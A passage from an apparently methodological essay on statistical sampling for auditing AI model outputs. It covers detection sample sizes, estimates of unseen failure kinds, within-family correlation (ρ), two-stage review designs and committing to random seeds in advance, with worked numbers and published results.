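| Hold false certification under 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Raise the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Raise the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The three rows about odds compare a model that fails at the rate in the column heading, p, with one that fails at half that rate, which counts as safe here. Finding no failures in n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n, which is about a tenth when p is 1% and n is 458. These rows need about twice as many prompts as they would if "safe" meant never failing. The number of prompts in every row grows about tenfold when the failure is ten times rarer.

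Kaur concludes from the first column that public test sets of a few hundred prompts are large enough to find failures that happen about once in a hundred times, and that laboratories could claim more from a clean result than they do. But for a failure rate of 0.01%, a clean run on 520 prompts supports only an upper bound of 0.57%.

All these figures assume independent prompts. If the auditor reads ten outputs per family and the within-family correlation ρ is 0.2, the beta-binomial model raises the number of reviews needed to find a failure with a 1% rate from 299 to 560, spread over 56 families. The figures are a little lower for a fixed archive, because each review leaves fewer outputs to check. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 24 failures among 24,000 outputs (0.1%), the formula from the trout study gives about 2,815 random reviews, compared with 2,995 in Kaur's table.

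### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet

A sample may contain plenty of failures and still miss whole kinds of them. I. J. Good published the standard estimate of what is missing in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. It uses the kinds that turn up exactly once:

chance that the next output shows an unseen kind = (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of outputs reviewed)

If we set aside each reviewed output in turn, its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind occurs once. The share of outputs whose kind occurs once is therefore a good guess at how often one more output would be of a new kind.

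Suppose 400 random reviews turn up 16 failures of seven kinds. Four kinds occur once, one occurs twice and two occur five times each. If good outputs count as a kind already seen, the estimated chance that the next output shows a new kind of failure is 4/400, or 1%. Among failures alone, an estimated 4/16 belong to unseen kinds, so the kinds already seen cover an estimated 75% of failures.

This differs from the share of kinds that the auditor has found. Unseen kinds are usually rare, so there may be many of them. A related formula, the Chao 1 estimator, estimates their number by squaring the number of kinds seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here it gives eight, so the auditor would know seven of about fifteen kinds. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, found that simple estimators of this sort tend to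 be too low for varied populations when the sample is 1% to 5% of the whole. The auditor's sample of 400 from 24,000 is 1.7%, so the true number of unseen kinds may be higher than eight.

The estimate is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a proven error margin for N independent samples, which at 95% confidence is

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N)

The margin is about 26 percentage points for N = 400. It has to hold for every possible population, so the actual error will often be much smaller, but an auditor cannot present the 1% as a guarantee.

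The formula assumes independent draws, so it can mislead when several outputs come from one family. Suppose an auditor reviews ten outputs from each of 40 families, out of 400 in total. Four of the 40 families each have their own kind of failure, and each kind appears three times. No kind appears exactly once, so counting outputs gives an estimate of zero for unseen kinds. But each known kind came from a single family, which strongly suggests that the other 360 families contain more. The auditor should instead count the families in which each kind appears. Four kinds appear in exactly one family, so each additional family should add, on average, about 4/40, or 0.1, new kinds.

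Biologists count this way when organisms come in batches. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* combined up to 492 studies, treated each study as one sampling unit, and counted the kinds of microbe found in exactly one study, in exactly two, and so on. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review the estimators for such data, which need only a record of whether each kind appeared in each unit. The same problem arose when *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good-Turing estimate to items drawn from language models. The items came in groups, by repeated run and by prompt framing, so the raw sequence did not meet the formula's assumption.

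The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. In the same work, the researchers grouped items by wording, which kept paraphrases apart and made more items look unique, so they treat their curves as upper limits on novelty. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from body-worn motion sensors. When the researchers split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity, more of the same data fell into categories with too few examples. In the extreme case, a reviewer who describes every failure differently will never see the same kind twice, and the estimate will never fall below the failure rate.

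If an auditor keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it looks low enough, it is more likely to be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the auditor checks. The method works like a running bet that new kinds of failure have become rare. Each test that finds no new kind adds to the winnings, and each new kind reduces them. Large winnings are evidence that little remains unseen.

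They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. A language model described the failures, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 538 kinds. The bound was tighter than two others based on the Good-Turing estimate, including one that is valid only if the data are checked once. Even so, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of an unseen kind of failure was below 10%.

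Li and colleagues drew the sessions independently, which the guarantee requires, so an auditor who reads several outputs per family would have to treat each randomly drawn family as one test. Li and colleagues also suggest that developers count a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't have prevented it.

### The price of a promise about every family

Some audits need a separate claim about each family, for instance when each covers a different medicine or a different country's law. To rule out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence, the auditor must read 29 outputs from the family and find no failures, since 0.9^29 is 4.7%. For 400 families, that is 11,600 reviews, 29 times the budget. If each family has only 60 outputs and the auditor samples without replacement, 23 reviews per family are enough, but the total is still 9,200.

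European vets accept a similar tradeoff for a few units. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids*, a plan for a brain disease of deer, sets a target of 30 animals from each of up to 100 units, to detect infection in 10% of the animals within a unit and in 3% of units.

Even 29 clean reviews per family do not show that every family fails less than 10% of the time, because the 5% risk of missing a 10% failure rate applies to each family separately. If all 400 families failed at 10%, about 19 would still have no failures in their 29 reviews. The reviews also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate in a family that does fail. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error from 29 independent reviews is 5.6 percentage points.

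An option that takes fewer reviews is to set a precision target only for a few families, chosen in advance because failures there would do the most damage, and to set only a detection probability for the rest. Ten families at 23 reviews each use 230 of the 400 reviews, leaving 170 for the other 390 families. Reviewers can also read more outputs from a family when they find a failure in its sample, but those extra reviews need separate treatment in the estimate.

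### Matching the target to the harm

In *Principles for the Design and Conduct of Surveys*, an Australian guideline on diseases of aquatic animals, Cameron rejects using one sample size for every situation. He sets the standard of proof first, then designs the survey to meet it. An auditor can do the same by first defining the smallest failure worth catching.

If the harm is mild and common, such as a needlessly rude reply, it is enough to estimate the overall rate with a reasonable margin of error. If the harm is serious and a faulty template could cause it, the target should be a probability of catching at least one of a stated number of bad families. One review per family gives a 94% chance of catching at least one of four families that fail half the time, and a second review per family raises this to 99.6%. If there is only one such family, a 95% chance of catching it takes five reviews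 per family, or 2,000 in total. If even one bad output in the archive would be intolerable, reviewers must read 22,800 of the 24,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Kaur offers a way to decide how much evidence is enough. The auditor divides the harm of releasing an unsafe model by the harm of an unnecessary delay, then multiplies by the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. A clean test has to lower those odds by the resulting factor. If an unsafe release is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay and the odds are even, the factor is 100. The last row of Kaur's table then applies, and the auditor needs 915 prompts for a failure rate of 1% but 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. The harms and the starting odds are judgments, so the auditor should record them in the plan before drawing the sample.

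For the rarest harms, no practical sample is large enough to reach the target. Kaur treats 100,000 independent tests as the maximum anyone could run. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even finding no failures in all 100,000 tests would not double the odds that the model is safe. Such rates can still matter for a system with millions of users. In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) consider a model a meaningful safety concern even if it would tell fewer than one user in 100,000 to ignore a court summons.

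In that case, the auditor can look for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Bell and Fonseca sampled 1,000 responses to the court summons question from a small Meta model of the time and found 6 catastrophic ones. When they steered the sampling towards responses with a chosen spread of probabilities, they found 19 in one run and 28 in another. The steered runs show what the model can produce, but their raw counts are not failure rates.

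A deliberate search that finds nothing is good evidence of safety only if it would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur gives an invented example of a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this search finds nothing, that is as strong evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the failure rate in question is 0.1%. To know those percentages, a laboratory has to try the search on a model known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories publish the result.

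Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in any sample could do unlimited harm. For categories with this kind of risk, Kaur recommends no longer enlarging the test, stating that clean results cannot certify the category, and naming the other evidence on which the decision rests.

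## Dividing the review budget between families and outputs

An auditor with 400 reviews could read one output in each of 400 families, 20 outputs in each of 20 families, or something in between. The choice depends mainly on how alike the outputs in a family are, which ρ measures, and on how much extra time a reviewer needs to start on an unfamiliar family. In the running example, we assumed that ρ is 0.2, but a real auditor has to estimate it.

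### Estimating ρ from outputs already reviewed

The standard method is analysis of variance, which compares how much outcomes vary between families with how much they vary within them. It requires at least two reviewed outputs per family. Suppose reviewers run a small pilot audit with five random outputs from each of eight random families. They score each failure as 1 and each good output as 0, and find four failures.

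| Family | Failures among 5 outputs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 8 | 0 in each | 0 |
| All eight | 4 among 40 | 0.1 |

In a family with failure rate p, the squared distances of the five scores from their average add up to 5p(1 − p). This sum is 1.2 for family 1, 0.8 for family 2 and 0 for the rest. Dividing the total of 2.0 by 8 × (5 − 1) gives the *mean square within families*, W = 0.0625, which estimates the variance within families.

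The squared differences between the eight family rates and the overall rate of 0.1 add up to 0.32. Multiplying by 5 and dividing by 8 − 1 gives the *mean square between families*, B = 0.229.

B contains both kinds of variance. A family's observed rate is its true rate plus some luck in which outputs the reviewers drew. With m outputs per family, the variance of observed rates is therefore the variance between families plus 1/m of the variance within them. B is m times that, so (B − W)/m estimates the variance between families alone. Putting both estimates into the definition of ρ gives

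ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

which is (0.229 − 0.0625)/(0.229 + 4 × 0.0625), or about 0.35.

This estimate is fragile. Four failures can fall among eight families in five ways, and they lead to very different answers:

| How the four failures fall | B | W | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one family | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.75 |
| Three in one, one in another | 0.229 | 0.063 | 0.35 |
| Two in each of two | 0.171 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
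| Two in one, one in each of two others | 0.114 | 0.088 | 0.06 |
| One in each of four | 0.057 | 0.100 | −0.09 |

A single failure in a different family can change the estimate from 0.35 to 0.06. The estimate in the last row is negative because the failures are spread more evenly across families than they usually would be by chance. Analysts normally treat a negative estimate as zero, but here it is weak evidence that ρ is small.

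Rarer failures make this worse. At the running example's 4% failure rate, a pilot of 40 outputs contains 1.6 failures on average. If the archive has 69 bad families with about 14 failures each, roughly a third of such pilots will contain no failures, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Reading more outputs in the same eight families helps only a little, since on average only 1.4 of the eight will be bad.

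*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, measured this limit. A pilot ran a model two or three times on half of the coding problems, and its estimate of ρ differed from the value in the other half by 0.09 to 0.11 on average. With all five available runs, the average difference was still 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they assign whole clinics to a treatment. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, cites simulations by Eldridge and colleagues in which pilots were usually too small to estimate ρ precisely for the main trial.

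Past reviews of similar outputs are therefore a better source than a small pilot. An auditor who has neither can still put a ceiling on ρ. If the overall failure rate is p and no family fails more often than r, then

ρ ≤ (r − p)/(1 − p)

ρ reaches its ceiling when every family either fails at rate r or never fails. If p = 4% and no family fails more than 10% of the time, ρ is at most 0.06. For ρ to be 0.2, some family must fail at least 23% of the time.

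### Values measured on language models

Published estimates run from almost zero to above 0.9.

Two estimates of ρ, the share of variance that families account for, come from Qiu. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different names and numbers. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in a small model's success rates (ρ = 0.74 in a typical pilot). SWE-bench Verified consists of real software faults to fix from 12 code repositories, and the median ρ for tasks from the same repository was only 0.034.

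Clustering is much stronger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance test that generates about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, ρ for questions from the same rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. This gives a design effect of about 40, so thousands of questions provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. With each rule counted as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons between leading models was statistically significant.

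In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in Warsaw is, five times each and recorded whether they named a person. The 20 answers to each question had a ρ of 0.258, which gives the 2,400 answers an effective sample size of 407. ρ varied by country, with design effects of 2.31 for Poland and 8.86 for the Baltic states implying ρ values of about 0.07 and 0.41.

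Repeated judgments of the same item are often close to redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and on one test set those ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Different outputs from the same group can be much less redundant. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) grouped sentences by document and recorded whether each sentence's score from a language-processing model fell below a cutoff. Its analysis-of-variance estimates of the correlation within documents were 0.05 and 0.06.

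| What the members of a family share | ρ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The rule behind a maintenance question | 0.87 to 0.91 | *DiagnosticIQ* |
| The item that a model rates ten times | 0.50 to 0.93 | *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* |
| The coding problem that a model attempts repeatedly | about 0.78 | *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* |
| The template of a mathematics problem | 0.74 | Qiu |
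| The question put to four models | 0.26 | Żatuchin |
| The document a sentence comes from | 0.05 to 0.06 | *The Exceedance Design Effect* |
| The repository of a programming task | 0.034 (median) | Qiu |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that allowing for clustering by prompt left the standard errors unchanged (a median ratio of 1.000) in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. This result does not belong in the table because more than 99.9% of the prompts had only one judgment for a given pair of models. With one judgment per family, the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is, so the result can't be used to estimate ρ.

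### What makes ρ high or low

How much family members have in common explains much of the range. Two variants of a mathematics template need the same reasoning, whereas two faults in the same repository may involve unrelated code. Some of the remaining similarity comes from task difficulty. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of the SWE-bench tasks, the median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

Randomness in the model's responses lowers ρ because it makes outputs differ within a family. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen compare pairs of answers under 48 wordings of its instructions, with repeated calls for each wording. At a temperature of 1, wording accounted for about 3% of the combined variation from wording and repeated calls. At a temperature of 0, it accounted for about 90%, because repeated calls nearly always gave the same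 verdict.

Averaging has a similar effect. Qiu's 0.74 is based on each problem's success rate over 16 attempts, which removes much of the luck in a single attempt. A reviewer who judges one response to each prompt would see a lower ρ on the same templates. Żatuchin's 0.258 may be low because it pools models that behave differently. One model named a person in 38% of its answers and another in 9%, which adds variation within every question.

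ρ also belongs to a particular model. Among the 129 systems whose SWE-bench results Qiu used, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. None of the values in the table comes from people judging rare safety failures, so an auditor who borrows one should check how the plan performs if ρ is several times higher.

### The variance of a two-stage sample

In a two-stage sample, the auditor draws a of the A families in the archive, then m of the M outputs in each. The resulting estimate can be wrong in two ways:

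- The drawn families may fail more or less often than the archive as a whole.
- The outputs read in a family may fail more or less often than that family does.

The second error averages out to zero whichever families the auditor drew, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the variance between families is σ_b², the average rate across *a* randomly drawn families has variance σ_b²/*a*. If the variance within families is σ_w² and the auditor reads *am* outputs in total, the second error adds σ_w²/(*am*).

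Both terms are too large for a limited archive. If the auditor draws all A families, none is missing and the first error disappears. If the auditor reads all M outputs in each drawn family, the second disappears. Sampling without replacement shrinks each variance in proportion to the share left out:

variance = (1 − a/A) × σ_b²/a + (1 − m/M) × σ_w²/(am)

In the running example, the total variance of a single outcome is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Of this, 0.00768 lies between families and 0.03072 within them, because ρ = 0.2. The table below gives variances in squared percentage points, and every row uses 400 reviews.

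| Families × outputs in each | Variance from the choice of families | Variance from the choice of outputs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 200 × 2 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 100 × 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| 40 × 10 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 1.54 |
| 20 × 20 | 3.65 | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| 400 outputs at random from the archive | – | – | 0.97 |

Concentrating the reviews in fewer families greatly increases the error from the choice of families and barely changes the error from the choice of outputs. If the auditor read all 60 outputs in each of 40 families, the variance from the choice of outputs would be zero, but the standard error would still be 1.31 points. Those 2,400 reviews would give a less precise estimate than reading one output in every family.

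Drawing 200 families and reading two outputs in each is about as precise as a simple random sample of 400 outputs. Two outputs from one family partly repeat each other, but covering half of all families makes up for that. The basic formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ leaves out the gain from that coverage.

An auditor can rank the designs without knowing ρ. If ρ were 0.034, the standard error would be 0.95 points for one output from each of 400 families and 1.03 points for ten outputs from each of 40. If ρ were 0.74, the errors would be 0.50 and 2.57 points. The first design has the smaller error in both cases, so when every review costs the same, an auditor who is unsure about ρ should spread the reviews across as many families as possible. This also gives the best chance of catching a fault confined to a few families.

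### When a new family takes extra time

The first output reviewed from a family often takes longer than the others. If the family is about drug doses, the reviewer may have to look up the correct doses before judging the first output, and can then judge the next one faster. Suppose starting on a family takes c₁ = 5 minutes and judging each output takes c₂ = 2 minutes.

Reviewing a families with m outputs in each takes T = a(c₁ + c₂m) minutes. Leaving the finite-population corrections aside, the variance is proportional to (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)/a. Replacing a with T/(c₁ + c₂m) shows that, for a fixed amount of time, the auditor should make this product as small as possible:

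(c₁ + c₂m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

When we multiply this out, two terms depend on m. One is c₂ρm, the cost of repetitive reading, which rises with m. The other is c₁(1 − ρ)/m, which falls as each family's starting time is spread over more outputs. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best m = √( (c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If each family adds 5 minutes of review time, each output adds 2 minutes, and the within-family correlation ρ is 0.2, the best number of outputs to review per family is √(2.5 × 4), or about 3. The finite-population corrections raise it only from 3.2 to 3.3.

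Reviewing one output from each of 400 families takes 2,800 minutes at these rates. The table shows other ways the auditor could use that time.

| Outputs per family | Families | Reviews | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 311 | 622 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 254 | 762 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 186 | 930 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 112 | 1,120 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 62 | 1,240 | 1.10 |

Anything from two to five outputs per family is nearly as good as the optimum, so rough estimates of ρ and the review times are enough. With the same review times, the formula gives about 8 outputs per family at ρ = 0.034 and 1 at ρ = 0.74. The auditor can measure how long reviews take by timing the first output from a family and then the next few.

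*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* applies the same square-root rule to coding tests, where preparing a new, verified problem costs more than running the model again on an existing one. If only the runs cost anything, one run per problem is best. Repeated runs become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it costs as much as about 88 runs. Here too, misjudging the cost of a problem does little harm. If problems cost ten times as much as assumed, using five runs makes the interval 1.3% wider than it would be with the best number of runs, and if they cost a tenth as much, 9% wider.

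### Families with unequal numbers of reviews

When families differ in size, Anglin cites Kish for putting the average into the design effect formula, and calls this a reasonable approximation. As the five groups of interviews in Kalton and colleagues' example showed, it can understate the loss. The usual adjustment is to weight each family's number of reviews by that same number:

m′ = Σ mᵢ² / Σ mᵢ

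where mᵢ is the number of reviews in family i. This is the family size that a typical *review* belongs to, whereas the plain average is the size of a typical family.

Suppose 400 reviews fall in 40 families, with 4 reviews in each of 30 families and 28 in each of the other 10. The plain average is 10 reviews per family, which gives a design effect of 2.8 at ρ = 0.2. The weighted average is (30 × 16 + 10 × 784)/400 = 20.8, which gives a design effect of 5.0. The effective sample size is therefore about 81, not 143.

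Real collections can be just as uneven. The 946 documents in *The Exceedance Design Effect* have between 3 and 197 sentences each, with a plain average of 14.8 and a weighted average of 26.4. Adjusting with the weighted average is still only approximate. For a cutoff that 90% of sentences fall below, the analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ was 0.063, which gives a design effect of about 2.6, but repeatedly drawing whole documents gave a measured value of 2.1. The adjustment assumes that ρ is the same in all families and that large families fail as often as small ones, and neither assumption quite held in this collection.

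An auditor can avoid most of this by choosing how many outputs to read from each family, because m′ depends on the number reviewed. But reading the same number from a large family and a small one gives their outputs different chances of selection, so the estimate has to account for the difference.

### A test of the formula on real results

Qiu checked whether the two-stage formula can predict how much precision a test will lose by using fewer families. Qiu estimated ρ on one part of a data set, predicted the spread of scores for several designs, and then drew thousands of samples from another part to measure the actual spread.

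For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu used 250 templates that other researchers had derived from 100 original questions at three levels of difficulty. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each template 64 times. In each of 20 random splits, 15 original questions served as the pilot and the other 85 supplied the samples for checking. Every sample had 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, and only the number of templates changed. On the full set of templates, the standard deviation of the score was:

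- 2.7 points with 100 templates and one problem from each
- 3.9 points with 50 templates
- 6.6 points with 20 templates
- 9.2 points with 10 templates.

The choice of templates alone could therefore make two models' scores differ by ten points on such a ten-template test, and ordinary confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the published results of 129 systems on the same 500 tasks. In each of 100 random splits, Qiu used ten systems to estimate ρ and the other 119 for the check. Every sample had 40 tasks. The next table shows each design's spread as a multiple of a baseline's spread. The baseline was one problem per template on GSM-Symbolic and 40 random tasks on SWE-bench.

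| Design | Predicted by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) | Predicted by the two-stage formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 templates × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 repositories × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

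The finite-population corrections account for most of the difference between the two predictions. On GSM-Symbolic, the baseline drew 40 of 85 templates at one level and 30 of 40 at another. Sampling such large shares made the baseline more precise than the simple formula predicts, so that formula underestimated the ratio by 13% to 21%. On SWE-bench, the corrections lower the predictions. Without them, the two-stage formula's predictions were 25% to 35% too high. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so a sample that includes eight of them is close to a stratified one, which is why it had less spread than the baseline.

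The figures in the table are medians. In single GSM-Symbolic splits, the prediction error ranged from −13% to +16%. On SWE-bench, the prediction described a typical system, and systems with a higher ρ than the pilot's had a wider spread. Those SWE-bench designs were also biased. Qiu drew repositories with equal probability regardless of size, which pulled the plain average 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

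#### How large the pilot must be

With 6 original questions in the GSM-Symbolic pilot, the error in the prediction for ten templates was between −38% and +20% in 90% of splits. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to −11% to +16%, and it was about the same with 24. Qiu recommends at least 15 families, with several problems from each. On SWE-bench, where results already existed, even three earlier systems gave a median error of 1%.

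A pilot of that size would be much less informative for a human audit of rare failures. Fifteen families with four reviews each would use 60 of the 400 reviews in the running example and contain 2.4 failures on average. Qiu's 15-question pilot had 2,560 graded answers, and correct and wrong answers were both common. It also took more model calls than the 1,600 in the test it was meant to plan, so a pilot like this is worthwhile only if the auditor uses its estimate of ρ for several audits. Each completed audit can then provide the estimate for the next.

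#### A leak through the seed questions

Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates separately at each difficulty level. No template was in both the pilot and the check, but one original question could supply an easy template to the pilot and a harder one to the check. As a result, between 28 and 37 of the pilot's roughly 35 original questions were also in the check, depending on the split.

Splitting by original question hardly changed the estimate of ρ for single attempts (0.73 to 0.74), but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.28 for *pass@16*, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Some of that fall may be due to the new pilot having fewer questions, since a clean pilot with 24 questions gave 0.42 again. The result matters for audits that count a prompt as failed if any of several responses is bad, because pass@16 has the same form and Qiu's pilots estimated its ρ poorly (anywhere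 from 0 to 0.61). An auditor who builds families from seed questions should likewise keep each seed entirely in the pilot or entirely in the check.

#### A good prediction for the wrong reason

MATH-500 is a set of competition problems with no record of shared sources. Qiu grouped the problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty and treated each group as a family. Drawing all the problems from 12 random groups multiplied the spread by 2.87, compared with the 3.14 predicted by the simple formula.

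The samples also differed in their mix of subjects and difficulty, and when Qiu kept that mix constant, ordinary confidence intervals became reliable again. So their earlier unreliability doesn't show that the problems in each group had a common origin. The formula works for any grouping that explains some of the variance. A high ρ for prompts grouped by topic may therefore mean only that some topics are harder, which the auditor can deal with by fixing each topic's share of the sample. To find out whether templates also matter, the auditor should estimate ρ for templates within each topic.

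Qiu's test used answers scored as right or wrong, with one model on GSM-Symbolic and one set of tasks on SWE-bench. Several of the 129 SWE-bench systems share parts, so they are not all independent. The study supports the variance formula under those conditions, but it doesn't show that ρ from one model can be used to plan the audit of another.

### Prompts, wordings and repeats

Some budgets have to cover more than two levels. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides one among test items, wordings of the instruction that accompanies every item, and repeated calls. If N items each appear in V wordings and the tester makes R calls for each combination, the main terms of the variance are

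variance ≈ (items)/N + (wordings)/V + (items × wordings)/(NV) + (repeats)/(NVR)

Each name in brackets stands for the variance from that source. "Items × wordings" is the variance from a change of wording helping some items and hurting others. Adding items shrinks every term except the second, so a test with only one wording keeps that wording's error however many items it has. Adding repeats shrinks only the last term.

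Messing tried three ways of using a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The first made three calls per item in a single wording. The second made one call per item, with as many items as the limit allowed. The third estimated the variances from a pilot of 30 items, then chose between more items, wordings and repeats.

Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and differences between wordings for 2.7%, so the third method sampled new items first and added new wordings only after it had used the remaining 170 items. At every budget, the method with three calls per item had 1.6 to 2.4 times the third method's error. The one-call method stopped improving once it ran out of items, and at large budgets its error was about twice the third method's.

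The small share for wordings depends on Messing's decision to leave out a fifth wording, which did not ask for the answer as a letter and so caused the software to cut off many responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the wordings' share to 70%. One faulty wording in a pilot can therefore produce a misleading plan.

The wordings term does not apply to an audit of a fixed archive, because the prompts already have their wording. It does apply if the auditor wants to know how the model behaves under instructions that the archive doesn't contain. For example, if a developer generated all 24,000 outputs with the same hidden instructions, reviewing more families will not show how the model behaves under different instructions.

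Messing also analysed 141 responses from a safety test, each scored by three language-model judges. Disagreements involving the judges made up 73% of the variance, and repeated calls made up less than 0.5%. These figures may not apply to human reviewers, but they suggest checking how much reviewers differ before paying for more outputs.

### When more outputs per family are worth reading

Starting time is the most common reason to read several outputs from a family. Another is that the sample already includes every family. Once the auditor has reviewed one output from each of the 400 families, any further reviews must go to families already seen. Reviewing a second output from each still lowers the standard error from 0.87 to 0.61 points. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) deals with a similar situation, in which the tester keeps every task in a fixed test and decides only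 how often to repeat each one.

A second output per family also lets the auditor estimate ρ and meets Yates's condition for estimating the sample's own error. With 400 reviews, the auditor reads two outputs in each of 200 families and accepts a standard error of 0.97 points instead of 0.87.

Families whose results vary more should get more reviews. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, uses a rule from the statistician Jerzy Neyman that divides the budget among questions in proportion to the standard deviation of their results. For pass or fail outcomes this is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the failure rate, so a family that fails half the time gets about two and a half times as many reviews as one that fails 4% of the time. These rates are unknown beforehand, so the paper proposes taking a few samples from every question first and using the results to divide the rest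 of the budget.

The first step is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 14 of a family's 60 outputs are failures and the auditor starts by reviewing three. All three will be good 44% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the family gets no more reviews and its estimated failure rate stays at zero. In the other 56% of cases, the extra reviews bring the estimate close to the true 23%. The estimate therefore averages about 13%. The auditor can avoid this bias by giving every family a minimum number of extra reviews and calculating the estimate from those extra reviews alone.

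Even without that bias, small pilots can make uneven allocation worse than an even split. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* cites a proof of this by Cai and Rafi (2024) and similar severe failures that Morikawa and colleagues found in model evaluations in 2026. Lee tested a related method in simulation, drawing from existing human judgments of which of two models is better. The method collects a few judgments on each type of prompt, then concentrates on the types where the models seem to differ most. On Chatbot Arena, it did no better on average than a proportional split and sometimes did worse. On MT-Bench, a smaller test with a fixed set of prompts, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain coming from a few pairs of models.

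## Drawing a random sample with equal or unequal chances

Once the archive list is final, a few lines of code can draw the sample. For a simple random sample, the auditor gives each of the 24,000 outputs a random number, sorts the list by that number and takes the first 400. For a stratified sample, the auditor does the same within every family and takes the first one or two outputs from each. For a two-stage sample, the auditor sorts the families by random number, keeps the first 40, and then draws ten outputs from each in the same way.

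Sorting the whole list also makes the sample easy to extend. If the auditor later finds money for 100 more reviews, adding the next 100 outputs on the list turns a simple random sample of 400 into one of 500.

Anyone with the same archive, software version and random seed can repeat the draw. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), a study of social bias in language models, gives its seed as 20260722. But a recorded seed doesn't prove that the auditor tried only one. Someone who already had accurate automated scores for the outputs could try 20 seeds, keep the sample with the fewest failures, and report a failure rate of little more than 2% instead of 4%. The auditor should therefore commit to a seed before anyone can see which outputs it selects, for example by naming a future lottery result as the source.

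### Outputs that nobody can judge

Some outputs in the sample will be cut off, corrupted, or in a language no reviewer reads. Suppose reviewers cannot judge 20 of the 400 outputs and find 15 failures among the other 380. The failure rate is 3.9% if the 20 unjudged outputs fail at the same rate as the rest, 3.8% if none of them fail, and 8.8% if they all fail.

Taking replacements from the queue brings the number of reviews back to 400, but the estimate then describes only the outputs that reviewers can judge, and the others may fail more often. Gan and colleagues treat a response with no clear answer as missing and never count it as unbiased.

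Financial auditors follow a stricter rule under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling. They may replace an item only if the test doesn't apply to it, such as a properly cancelled payment. If they can't carry out the test or a suitable alternative, they must count the item as a failure. An auditor of model outputs could follow the same rule or report the range from 3.8% to 8.8%, as long as the plan specifies which before the draw.

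### Haphazard picks and blocks of the log

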